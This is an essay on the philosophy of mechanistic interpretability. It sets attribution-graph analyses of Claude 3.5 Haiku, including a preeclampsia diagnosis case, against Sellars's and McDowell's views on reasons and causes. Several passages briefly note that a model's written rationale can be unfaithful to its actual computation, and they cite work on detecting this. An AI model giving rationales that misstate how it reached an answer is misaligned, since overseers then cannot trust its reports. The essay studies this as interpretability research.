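# The Space of Reasons and the Realm of Law: Can a Neural Network's Mechanism Justify Its Decision?

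## Reasons, causes and what a circuit analysis shows

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. These weights are set by training rather than written by a programmer, so even a network's makers usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. In philosophy, justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold or a decision right to make. Philosophers have arguments, most of which predate neural networks, that a network's inner workings cannot provide grounds for accepting its decisions.

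Suppose a doctor is seeing a woman who is seven months pregnant and has high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and the doctor decides to ask whether she has had any trouble with her vision. A full account of what caused that decision would mention the doctor's training, perhaps a similar patient last month, and in the end events in the doctor's brain. But the question is the right one to ask because high blood pressure late in pregnancy can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition, and disturbed vision would suggest that it is becoming severe. This justification is about the patient rather than the doctor, so it would be just as good if a student or a machine had asked the question.

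Philosophers of action and belief usually make finer distinctions. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of a belief or decision. An *operative reason* is the consideration, good or bad, on which someone actually based the belief or decision. A *causal explanation* is an account of how the belief or decision came about, and it may include things nobody would offer as a consideration, such as a sleepless night.

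These tend to coincide in a competent doctor, but they can be completely different. Suppose a man walking in the hills turns back. A flood has carried away the footbridge ahead of him, which is an excellent reason to turn back, but he doesn't know that. He turns back because he misread the next day's forecast as that day's and expects a thunderstorm, though the afternoon stays dry. On most days a forecast like that would not have stopped him, but he skipped breakfast and hunger has made him anxious. The missing bridge justifies turning back, the expected storm is the reason he acted on, and a physiologist could explain a good part of why he turned without knowing about the bridge.

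The walker made the right decision but had no good reason for making it. So even when a decision is right, what makes it right may have played no part in why it was made. This matters for machines, which often give correct answers by routes nobody has examined. Philosophers disagree about the harder question of whether acting for a reason is just a special way of being caused to act.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

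Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network itself, not the software around it, such as the part that picks one word from the network's list of probabilities. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a step-by-step chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps, and a falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with explanation by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. The definition itself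 does not require an explanation to state what a component is supposed to do, or whether it does it well.

The most important method here comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which internal elements influenced which others and the output, and how strongly. A *circuit* is a connected set of these elements that together carry out part of the computation.

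A language model receives text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this in layers. Attention components move information between positions in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each position. Listing the active neurons mostly fails to explain an output, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many of them.

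The researchers therefore train a second set of units, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of the blocks of neurons, and they penalise it for having many units active at once. These units are called *features*. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading passages of text that activate it, and they label it accordingly. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*.

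Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for an internal component and for what that component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it represents the content. The nodes of an attribution graph are vehicles, so a "preeclampsia feature" is a unit in a computation that takes some numerical value, and its label records what people take it to represent.

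For a given prompt, the researchers next calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values that the original model gave them, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The influences that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", which feed into features but which nobody can interpret. With these corrections the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match holds by construction, though, so it is no evidence that the stand-in and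 the original get there in the same way.

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of connections. An algorithm deletes the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output, and Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers then group nodes with related meanings by hand and draw the simplified diagram shown in the papers.

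All of this describes the stand-in, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by turning a group of features up or down in the original and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied Austin. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. It is hard to see how a model that had only memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin could do this.

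### How much a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. They write that even in those cases, the graphs show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The other measurements in *Circuit Tracing* are mixed. Without its corrections, the best stand-in for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with very high confidence. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects researchers measured when they removed the earlier feature from the original model. The stand-in and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after an intervention,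 but the discrepancies compounded over many layers. These results give decent support to coarse claims, such as that a certain group of features matters to a certain answer, but much less to the details of a long chain. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the graphs are also incomplete, because every error node is a gap in the causal chain.

Attention was the most serious omission in the first graphs. They recorded that information had moved from one position to another, but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, it chose B. The graph traced this choice to features for the letter B, which does not explain how the model singled out 1945. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) supplied much of the missing explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They broke attention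 down into interactions between pairs of features and found "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. They could change the model's choice by turning these features down there and up on another option. The OpenMOSS group has since put interpretable attention components into the graph itself, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now generates such graphs for a small open model.

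Work from 2026 has also reduced the manual work the method requires and applied it more widely. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, which is slow to do by hand, although the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores how the features influence one another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the technique to a model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies it to whole sentences of a model's written reasoning, whereas the original papers traced one token at a time.

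Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging about faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at that year's ICML machine-learning conference, describes how the stand-in can reproduce a model's behaviour but misdescribe its computation. The researchers hand-built a tiny network that checks whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. It works in two stages, checking each pair and then combining the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly but activated no features for the second stage. It went straight from inputs to answer, like a lookup table. The penalty on active features encourages this, because an early feature can write to all the later layers while adding little to the penalty. A longer version on the forum LessWrong adds evidence from real language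 models. In Google's Gemma 2, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas it was spread evenly across layers in graphs from transcoders trained separately for each layer. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of a real model.

The fault is leaving out steps. A graph has some protection against this criticism if it shows an intermediate step and the output changes as predicted when researchers suppress that step in the original model. A graph that shows only a direct route from input to output has very little protection.

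### The preeclampsia case

The medical example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is of the better-protected kind. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short description of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The prompt then asked which single further symptom the doctors should ask about.

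The model's answer was visual disturbances, and its other leading candidate was proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are important signs of preeclampsia. The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but features associated with the condition were active inside the model before it had written anything. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word itself, some to discussions of the condition's symptoms, and others to almost any text about it. The researchers grouped them together.

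In the simplified graph, features for the pregnancy, the abdominal pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver results feed into the preeclampsia group. The pregnancy features have by far the strongest influence, the blood pressure features come next, and the rest add little. The facts of the case also activate a rival group for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place. The preeclampsia group activates features for further signs that would confirm the diagnosis, including the visual problems and the proteinuria that headed the model's list of answers.

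If the graph is right, suppressing the group for preeclampsia, the leading diagnosis, in the original model should change the answer, and it did. The features for the confirming signs switched off, and the model's most likely suggestion became to ask about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders, the runner-up diagnosis. This is about as clean a result as the method has produced, and it makes it unlikely that the labels fit only by coincidence.

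After answering, the model wrote a rationale that named preeclampsia and called visual disturbances a warning sign of its severe form. The rationale agrees with the graph, though a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation.

The researchers caution that this is one brief case with textbook symptoms and that many other features were active at the same time. They also warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Another case in the same paper was less clear. A 45-year-old man reports fatigue, mild breathlessness and ankles that swell by evening, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues consider this an excellent question because it helps to tell heart failure from an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input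 from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. Like the walker who turned back from the missing bridge, the model may have made the right decision without a good reason.

Lindsey and colleagues hope that graphs like these will help clinicians trust a model more or less, as appropriate, and combine its reasoning with their own. That hope is compatible with treating the graph only as an explanation, or as evidence of how the model will behave with the next patient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further, writing that the reason a model makes a prediction is contained in its internal mechanisms, and that interpretability researchers should believe the prediction based on the explanation found inside the model, not only on its track record. "Reason" in the first claim could mean a cause, an operative reason or a justifying reason.

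The disputed claim takes "reason" to mean a justifying reason. It holds that the preeclampsia graph could justify the diagnosis, so that showing the graph to a colleague who asked why preeclampsia was the right thing to suspect would answer the question. The philosophers who reject this claim hold that to justify a belief is to place it in what Wilfrid Sellars called the "space of reasons", and that no diagram of causes does this by itself.

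## Sellars: judging that something is justified is not describing it

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) believed that science is the final authority on what exists. He also believed that no scientific account of a belief, however complete, is a judgment about whether the belief is justified. Many of his readers have found it hard to hold both views.

Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) is a long paper that began as three lectures in London. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind, called it the most influential paper of its period, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Sellars. It attacks what Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that knowledge of the world rests on experiences that count as knowledge by themselves, whatever else a person knows or has learned. His first target was the theory of sense data, on which seeing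 a tomato begins with an awareness of something like a red patch. Some defenders of the theory had analysed this awareness in terms of how such patches are related, such as which ones appear side by side or regularly follow one another.

Sellars objects in section 5 that nobody could build knowledge out of such materials. He calls it a "radical mistake" to think that epistemic facts, such as the fact that someone knows something, can be fully analysed into facts of other kinds. He compares it to the "naturalistic fallacy", the philosopher G. E. Moore's name for defining "good" as some natural property such as being pleasant. Moore's argument against such definitions is disputed, but the comparison shows what sort of mistake Sellars had in mind. Calling something good recommends it, and defining "good" as "pleasant" leaves out that recommendation.

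Sellars adds that even many subjunctives, statements about what would have happened if things had been different, would not help. The experiments that support an attribution graph produce such statements. For example, if researchers suppress the preeclampsia features, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests asking about appetite. If Sellars is right, these results give a causal account more support but don't turn it into a justification. But he gives no argument for this in section 5, where he says he will press the point later.

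### The logical space of reasons

Sellars goes on to discuss a very simple case of knowledge, in which Jones looks at something green and says "This is green." A thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it knows the temperature, so Jones must have something the thermometer lacks. Sellars says Jones's report has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there. A thermometer reading has this kind of authority too. The decisive requirement, he says, is that Jones must recognise the authority of his own report. He has to know that his saying "This is green" in normal conditions is a reliable sign of something green.

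This seems to lead to a regress, because Jones could only have learned that his reports are reliable from earlier observations, which would have needed the same backing. Sellars replies that Jones only has to be able to cite the earlier cases now. As a child he said "green" in front of green things without knowing anything about reliability, but he can remember those occasions today and use them as evidence. Sellars also thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what it means to call Jones a knower. In section 36 he writes that doing so places Jones's state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify or can justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically.

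The condition on Jones is very demanding. A two-year-old who sees a dog and says so seems to know that there is a dog, though she has no opinion about the reliability of her reports. But Sellars could give up the condition and keep the point about description. Someone can require much less for knowledge and still think that calling the child a knower credits her with a standing that entitles others to take her word, and doesn't just describe her.

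The claim that seems to pull the other way comes in section 41, where Sellars writes that "science is the measure of all things", of what is and of what is not. He means this quite literally. Speaking as a philosopher, he is prepared to say that the coloured objects of common sense do not exist, because they belong to a framework that science is replacing with a better one. The sentence contains a restriction, though: science is the measure "in the dimension of describing and explaining the world". If calling a belief justified does not describe it, then science could describe everything there is and still leave the question of justification open. Sellars did not think this made such language second-rate. In another paper, which OUPblog quotes, he wrote that many expressions empiricists had looked down on are "not inferior, just different". (John McDowell, who builds on section 36, thinks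 Sellars's use of "description" is too narrow.)

### Why the point covers all thought

Sellars extends the point from knowledge to hunches and wrong guesses because he thinks that having a concept already involves standards. A baby looking at a red ball has a sensation of red, but in his view the baby does not thereby notice that the ball is red. Noticing that requires the concept of red, so the concept cannot come from the noticing. Children acquire the concept through long public training in what to say about which things. Someone who has it can tell a correct use from a mistake and knows that "it's red all over" excludes "it's green all over".

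In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars says that a creature can think only if it can judge its own thoughts by standards, asking whether they are correct, relevant and supported by evidence. If no such standards applied to a state, it would not be about anything.

Sellars says something similar about meaning in section 49 of the 1956 paper. The statement that "Es regnet" means it is raining implies that Germans say "Es regnet" in much the same circumstances, and with much the same results, as English speakers say "It is raining". Sellars thinks the statement would be useless if it did not imply this, but he denies that it is shorthand for those causes and effects. It gives the meaning of the words, and so what would make them true or false.

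When researchers label a group of features in an attribution graph "preeclampsia", they rely on causal evidence about what activates the group and what it activates, and contrary evidence would refute the label. On Sellars's account, they do more than summarise that evidence, because they also treat the group's activity as something that could be correct or mistaken about a patient. Without its labels, the graph is strictly a causal diagram. The labels add an interpretation, which may be part of why the graph can look like an argument for the diagnosis.

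Sellars still allows that thinking may be a physical process. In the 1962 paper he imagines people following a foreign chess match by telegraph. They know which piece has moved without knowing what the pieces are made of, since a pawn is whatever plays a pawn's role. He thinks the concept of a thought also specifies a role, and he sees no barrier in principle to discovering that brain processes play it. (He found sensations much harder to account for in this way.) He mentions computer circuits in the same passage. So Sellars could allow that a circuit *is* a model's inference from symptoms to disease, while denying that describing the circuit amounts to judging whether the inference is justified.

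### Why Jones pays his debt

In *A Semantical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem* (1953), Sellars had already addressed how norms can be irreducible in a world where science explains everything that happens. He answered that "ought" is logically irreducible but causally reducible. People who quote the phrase about the space of reasons often leave out the claim of causal reducibility.

Sellars's example is the difference between "Jones ought to pay his debt" and "Jones feels that he ought to pay his debt". Suppose Jones repays money he borrowed from a neighbour. A psychologist might explain this by saying that his parents were strict about promises, so he feels he ought to pay, and that this feeling led him to do it. The word "ought" occurs in this explanation only in a report of what Jones feels, so the psychologist can give it without agreeing that Jones ought to pay. In the same way, someone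 who doesn't believe in ghosts can explain why Jones won't sleep in a certain house by saying that he thinks it is haunted.

If the neighbour had cancelled the debt on Thursday without telling Jones, Jones would no longer owe anything, but the explanation of why he paid would be just as good. It would fail if he had never felt that he ought to pay. Causal reducibility, in Sellars's sense, means that people can explain what Jones did, and even how human beings came to talk about duties, without asserting that anyone ought to do anything. Logical irreducibility means that no collection of such explanations includes or entails the claim that Jones ought to pay. A person could accept everything said about Jones's upbringing and feelings and still hold, without contradiction, that he owes nothing.

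The combination separates Sellars from two familiar positions in ethics. Philosophers who define "ought" in terms of ordinary facts, such as what produces happiness, deny the logical half. Others treat obligations as a special kind of fact that people somehow detect. They deny the causal half, because on their view explaining why people believe in obligations would require mentioning the obligations themselves.

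The psychologist's explanation in this example is not yet purely causal. "Jones feels that he ought" ascribes a thought to Jones, and on Sellars's own view, saying what a thought is about is more than describing it. Sellars's solution is to treat meaning as he treats "ought", as logically irreducible but causally reducible. This requires a causal account of how creatures come to speak and think according to rules, and the account cannot assume that they already understand rules.

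Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, gives such an account using the concept of *pattern-governed behaviour*, which shows a pattern because training has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The learner need not intend the pattern. For example, a small child's father is delighted when she says "green" at the lawn and corrects her when she says it at a tomato. He acts on his knowledge of how people ought to use the word, while she simply comes to fit the pattern. At this stage the rule sets a standard for her behaviour without giving her an instruction, roughly as "a clock ought to strike on the hour" does for a clock. Later she learns to apply the rule to herself and to other people. According to a post on the blog Waggish, Ludwig Wittgenstein held much the same view of linguistic rules.

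Sellars distinguishes following a rule from merely showing a regularity. He remarks in the 1956 paper that if every regularity counted as following a rule, thunder would be following a rule when it comes after lightning.

The definition fits the training of a language model rather well. Training makes the model more likely to produce some continuations and less likely to produce others, and the pattern appears whether or not the model intends anything. It is less clear that a model gets as far as the child, who eventually corrects her father.

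### Joining persons to science

The 1962 paper applies the two-part view to persons. Sellars contrasts two pictures of human beings in the world. In the *manifest image*, a refined version of common sense, they are persons who think, choose and answer to standards. In the *scientific image*, they are systems of imperceptible particles. He asks whether science could rebuild the concept of a person out of its own concepts, much as chemists can in principle rebuild biochemistry out of physics. He says this is impossible for a strictly logical reason, although he thinks such a reconstruction could survive the usual objection from free will. He claims the impossibility could be shown conclusively, but he offers only what he calls the essential clues.

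The main clue is Sellars's view that thinking of something as a person (his examples include a dolphin and a Martian) involves more than describing it. It means thinking of oneself and that being as members of one community, with rights and duties towards each other. The community's principles are shared intentions of the form "We shall do this in circumstances like these", and a person who thinks such a thought is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything. Sellars concludes that the framework of persons needs to be *joined* to the scientific image, not reconciled with it, because the scientific image lacks the language of intention, which further facts would not supply. Klemick's *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism* interprets Sellars's account of ethics along these lines, with "ought" statements expressing collective intentions that derive from a shared commitment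 to the general welfare.

This helps explain how Sellars can be strict about what exists and still accept norms. An intention such as "We shall keep our promises" is not a hypothesis about what the world contains, so a complete physics would neither confirm nor refute it.

### Left and right

Sellars's followers have mostly kept either his idea of the space of reasons or his claim that science is the measure of what exists. The philosopher Richard Rorty jokingly called the two groups left-wing and right-wing Sellarsians, and the names have stuck. Left-wing Sellarsians, including Rorty, McDowell and Robert Brandom, put the space of reasons first and largely set aside the claim about science. Right-wing Sellarsians, including Ruth Millikan and Paul Churchland, start from that claim and expect a scientific account of thought that either explains norms in terms of biology or replaces much of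 the common-sense picture.

James O'Shea argues in *Wilfrid Sellars: Naturalism with a Normative Turn* (2007) that both sides lose something. His reading centres on what he calls the "norm/nature meta-principle", which holds that when people accept a norm, their behaviour must show a corresponding regularity, but that describing the regularity is not the same as saying what the norm requires. Without the first claim, the space of reasons begins to look like a second world alongside the physical one. A scientist who rejected the second claim could explain all human reasoning and still have no way to say that any of it was good.

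O'Shea's reading seems closer to what Sellars wrote than either of the others, since the 1953 paper asserts both halves of it. But the dispute continues, and some defenders of a more scientific reading complain that anyone who keeps norms conceptually irreducible is already a left-wing Sellarsian. Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, follows O'Shea on Sellars but describes the quarrel between Sellars and McDowell as a stalemate over whether philosophers should try to fit norms into a scientific framework at all.

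### The diagnosis again

Suppose the researchers who traced the preeclampsia answer had a graph that contained no error nodes and explained every movement of information between positions, and could trace each weight back to the medical texts that shaped it. Causal reducibility implies that such a history is possible in principle. It would explain why the model proposed asking about the patient's vision. If it were extended to include an obstetrician who read the answer, it would also explain why she called it well justified. The researchers could give this whole explanation without asserting that the question was the right one to ask.

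Suppose a second model learned from corrupted records in which the same symptoms and test results always turned out to be gallstones, so it proposes asking about appetite. A history of that output could be just as complete and accurate. A researcher could describe both histories without endorsing either answer. She endorses the first when she adds a claim about the patient, that a blood pressure of 162/98 at 30 weeks is a reason to suspect preeclampsia.

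A naturalist will say that this addition is just another fact: many women with such symptoms have the disease. Sellars could accept the statistic but would say that calling it a *reason* goes further, because it commits the speaker to a view about what doctors ought to suspect. The case against mechanistic justification depends heavily on this claim, which Sellars asserted more often than he argued for.

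A graph is still useful on Sellars's view. If accepting a standard has to show up in regular behaviour, then evidence about what drives a model's answers is also evidence about which standards, if any, it is following. For instance, the weak links in the graph for the man with swollen ankles are some evidence against the claim that the model was weighing two diagnoses, however good its question was.

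## McDowell: two ways of making sense of an event

Sellars held that no description of causes amounts to a judgment that something is justified, but he gave little argument for this. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, offers an argument in *Mind and World* (1994). He begins with perception, asking how an experience could give someone a reason to believe anything if it is only an effect of the world on their body.

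McDowell thinks philosophers swing between two bad views of how experience relates to belief. On the first, a version of the Myth of the Given, raw sensation supports beliefs although it involves no concepts. On the second, only beliefs can support beliefs, so the world causes what people think but never gives them grounds for it. He says this would make thinking "a frictionless spinning in a void", which Byrne calls the best metaphor in the book (*Spin Control*, 1996). His objection to the first view, which matters more here, is that a bare impact from the world gives us "exculpations where we wanted justifications" (quoted in Jerry Fodor's 1995 review of the book for the *London Review of Books*).

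### Excuses and justifications

Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light when a lorry hits her car and pushes it over the line. Nobody would blame her for crossing on red, but the collision doesn't show that crossing was sensible. Now suppose a police officer waves another driver through the same red light. This driver is right to cross, and he can give the officer's signal as his reason.

Beliefs work the same way. If a hypnotist leaves a man convinced that it is raining, the man can't help believing it, and it would be unfair to criticise him. But he has no reason to believe it, and he would have none even if it happened to be raining. A woman who looks out of the window and sees the rain does have a reason. McDowell claims that if experience were only a bare impact, everyone would be in the hypnotised man's position. He proposes that experience already involves concepts. The woman sees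 *that it is raining*, which is also what she judges when she makes up her mind.

The same distinction applies to the diagnosis. Saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku was bound to ask about the patient's vision, given its weights and the prompt, is at best an excuse for the question. The same excuse would work equally well for the model that learned from corrupted records and asks about appetite. The patient's blood pressure, by contrast, supports asking about vision much better than asking about appetite.

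However, McDowell's argument is about impacts without content, while researchers label the nodes of an attribution graph with what they take them to represent. If a group of features really represents preeclampsia, it isn't a bare impact. Byrne raises a similar problem about perception. An experience might represent something as square even in a person who lacks the concept of a square. It would then have the same content as the belief that the thing is square, so why couldn't it be a reason for that belief?

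McDowell answers that a person's reasons have to be ones she could give, at least minimally. Byrne accepts this for the sake of argument and points out that the person can say "because it looks square". She needs the concept of a square to say this, but it doesn't follow that she needs it to have the experience. So a state could be a reason without itself involving concepts, as long as the person who relies on it has them. This makes the argument about excuses fairly weak against a graph with accurate labels, and the case against such a graph has to rest on McDowell's more general distinction between two kinds of understanding.

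### The realm of law

McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, describes two ways of making sense of something. One is to relate it to the reasons for and against it, as people do when they try to understand someone's action. The other is to understand it as the natural sciences do, for instance by showing that it is an example of what regularly happens. He calls the world as understood in this second way the *realm of law*.

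When an obstetrician orders a urine test, a colleague can understand the order by learning that the patient's blood pressure is high and that protein in her urine would support a suspicion of preeclampsia. These facts make the order seem reasonable. A physiologist could explain the same event as a movement of the obstetrician's hand, which seems predictable given that nerve signals of a certain kind regularly produce such movements.

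McDowell distinguishes the two explanations by the kind of sense each makes of the obstetrician's order, not by treating one as giving reasons and the other causes. In a footnote in *Mind and World*, he questions the idea that causal connections belong only to thinking outside the space of reasons. The high reading may well have caused the obstetrician to order the test. In his Münster replies, he adds that an event conforms to a law only "under a description", so the same event may also have a description that places it among reasons. Donald Davidson had taken this view of mental events. McDowell also finds it plausible that laws govern the "sub-personal machinery" that underlies thought, such as nerve cells. He could therefore accept an attribution graph as an account of a model's machinery.

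*Bald naturalism* is McDowell's name for the view that talk of reasons can fit within the realm of law. In its simplest form, the view is that natural science could restate everything people say about reasons. Wright explains well why this is hard in *Human Nature?*, a 1996 review that is otherwise very critical of the book. Suppose neuroscientists identified the beliefs and desires behind an action with particular items in the brain. This would not turn the rational explanation into a causal one, because a description of those items would leave out what the person believed and wanted, and so hide the relation that made the action reasonable. Similarly, finding the features that represent preeclampsia in a model doesn't explain why high blood pressure is evidence of the condition.

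McDowell argues that reasons can lie outside the realm of law and still be part of nature, because human beings acquire a *second nature*, the habits of thought and action they get from their upbringing. His model is Aristotle's account of ethics, in which a decent upbringing teaches people to see what a situation requires of them. He compares learning to respond to reasons with puberty, because both are part of normal human maturation.

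Second nature doesn't have to involve reasons. McDowell says rolling over on command can be second nature to a dog. By that undemanding standard, training gives both language models something very like a second nature, including the one trained on corrupted records. McDowell accepts that in people, too, a vice is as much second nature as a virtue. To find out which of two people has learned to see things correctly, we have to think about the things themselves. For the two models, that means thinking about what the patient's symptoms indicate.

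### Mechanisms without laws

An interpretability researcher might object that circuit analyses hardly mention laws. The Dallas graph, for instance, explains one answer from one model without citing a law. *A Second Naturalization for a Second Nature* makes the general point against McDowell that "not every scientific explanation is a lawful one". If McDowell contrasts reasons only with laws, his argument may not apply to mechanisms.

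The particular arrangement of features mostly explains why the model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento". The formula for how much one feature influences another can't explain this by itself, because it holds for every pair of features in every graph. So finding laws like this one inside the circuit isn't enough to save the original contrast.

McDowell came to see a related problem by thinking about animals, whose behaviour often makes sense in a way that has little to do with laws. In his Münster replies, he admitted that the book had an "unsatisfactorily monolithic conception" of what contrasts with reasons, and that its bald naturalist was perhaps a straw man. McDowell (2018) makes the correction explicit in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, where he says that bringing an event under a law is "only a particularly vivid example" of making sense of it without placing it among reasons.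 Physics and biology may explain things in very different ways, but his contrast requires only that neither explains them by placing them among reasons.

The corrected version does cover circuit analysis. A mechanistic account shows which parts produced an output and how the output would have changed if the parts had been different. Researchers could give such an account just as successfully if the output were gibberish. An explanation by reasons is possible only if something at least seemed to the person to favour what he did. The storm that the walker in the hills expected seemed to him to favour turning back, although it never came.

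The correction makes the contrast less precise, though. The 1994 version suggested simply checking whether an explanation works by citing laws. McDowell now says that we can characterise the other kinds of explanation simply as those that do not place things in the space of reasons. So besides pointing out that an account describes a mechanism, one has to say what is special about reasons and show that the account leaves it out.

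The labels on the preeclampsia graph run from symptoms to diagnosis to confirming signs, much as a good doctor's reasoning might. So someone who thinks the graph can justify the answer could say that it does place the answer among reasons. The corrected contrast isn't enough to refute this without an account of what responding to a reason involves.

### Responding to a reason as such

For McDowell, occupying the space of reasons in the primary sense means responding to reasons *as such*. Suppose an antelope sees a lion and runs. The danger is a reason to run, and McDowell says the antelope is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger. He also accepts that animals literally have purposes, awareness and even knowledge. But the antelope can't step back from its inclination to run and ask whether the lion is a good reason for running.

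A person may simply run when she sees a lion, but she can also ask whether she should. McDowell thinks language makes this possible, because someone who can say how things are can hold a fact "at arm's length" and consider whether it supports doing what it inclines her to do. This gives her a kind of freedom, since it is up to her whether to act on the inclination. Church (2006), in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, quotes an earlier essay in which McDowell says that God could not give wolves reason without also enabling them to ask "Why should I do this?"

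This leaves a real difference between people and other animals, but McDowell thinks the way an animal's goals and awareness shape its behaviour is a forerunner of the ability to respond to reasons. He also thinks that whether animals have concepts is largely a choice of terminology. We could say that the antelope has a concept of danger, as long as we recognise that it can't ask whether danger is a reason to run.

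The preeclampsia graph is evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the patient's blood pressure, which is in fact a reason. In this one respect the model is at least like the antelope. But the graph gives no evidence that the model could ask whether the blood pressure *should* count, since none of the groups in the simplified graph corresponds to that question and the model wrote its rationale after its answer.

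But a language model, unlike an antelope, can discuss whether a symptom is good evidence for a disease. McDowell was separating human beings from animals that lack language, so it is unclear how his account applies to a system that produces language but may lack the other abilities that go with it in people. If such a discussion can change what the model then concludes, that would be some evidence that the model responds to the blood pressure as a reason. Even then, the blood pressure would be what supports the diagnosis, and the circuit would be part of how the model came to respond to it.

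### Fodor's two questions

Fodor, who helped to develop the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, calls himself a "hairy naturalist". He believes that a complete psychology would tell the whole truth about the mind, and he points out that nobody has shown that bald naturalism must fail. He first asks McDowell why an excuse can't sometimes be a justification, and all the justification there is. Suppose I am looking at a tree. I can't help believing there is a tree in front of me, there is one, and psychologists can explain why I reliably get such things right. Fodor asks what else I could need for my belief to be justified.

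Fodor's observer has more than the excuse that he can't help his belief, because his beliefs about the weather are also reliable. The hypnotised man can't help his belief either, and he might even be right about the rain, but nothing makes his beliefs about the weather reliable. So if the observer is justified, it is because his beliefs are reliable, not because he can't help having them.

McDowell would still say that an observer needs a reason he can give. Fodor thinks such a reason is easy to give, since I can say that I believe there is a tree because I see it. McDowell could accept this reason, but he would add that the observer can offer it himself, whereas most observers know nothing about the psychologist's account of light and eyes. Byrne supposes that perceptual beliefs have only "schmeasons", his word for reliable causal connections, and asks what would be so bad about that. Having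 only schmeasons may matter very little for beliefs about trees, but it seems more serious for a diagnosis, where a colleague may disagree and ask the doctor to defend her view.

Fodor's second question is "How can what is not in the realm of law make anything happen?" McDowell can reasonably answer with his point about descriptions. The obstetrician's order makes things happen in the laboratory, and describing it as reasonable doesn't remove it from the physical world. Church thinks the facts people perceive have to belong to both the space of reasons and the realm of law anyway. The growth of a flame, for example, gives someone a reason to believe things and also depends lawfully on oxygen. The patient's blood pressure belongs to both domains too.

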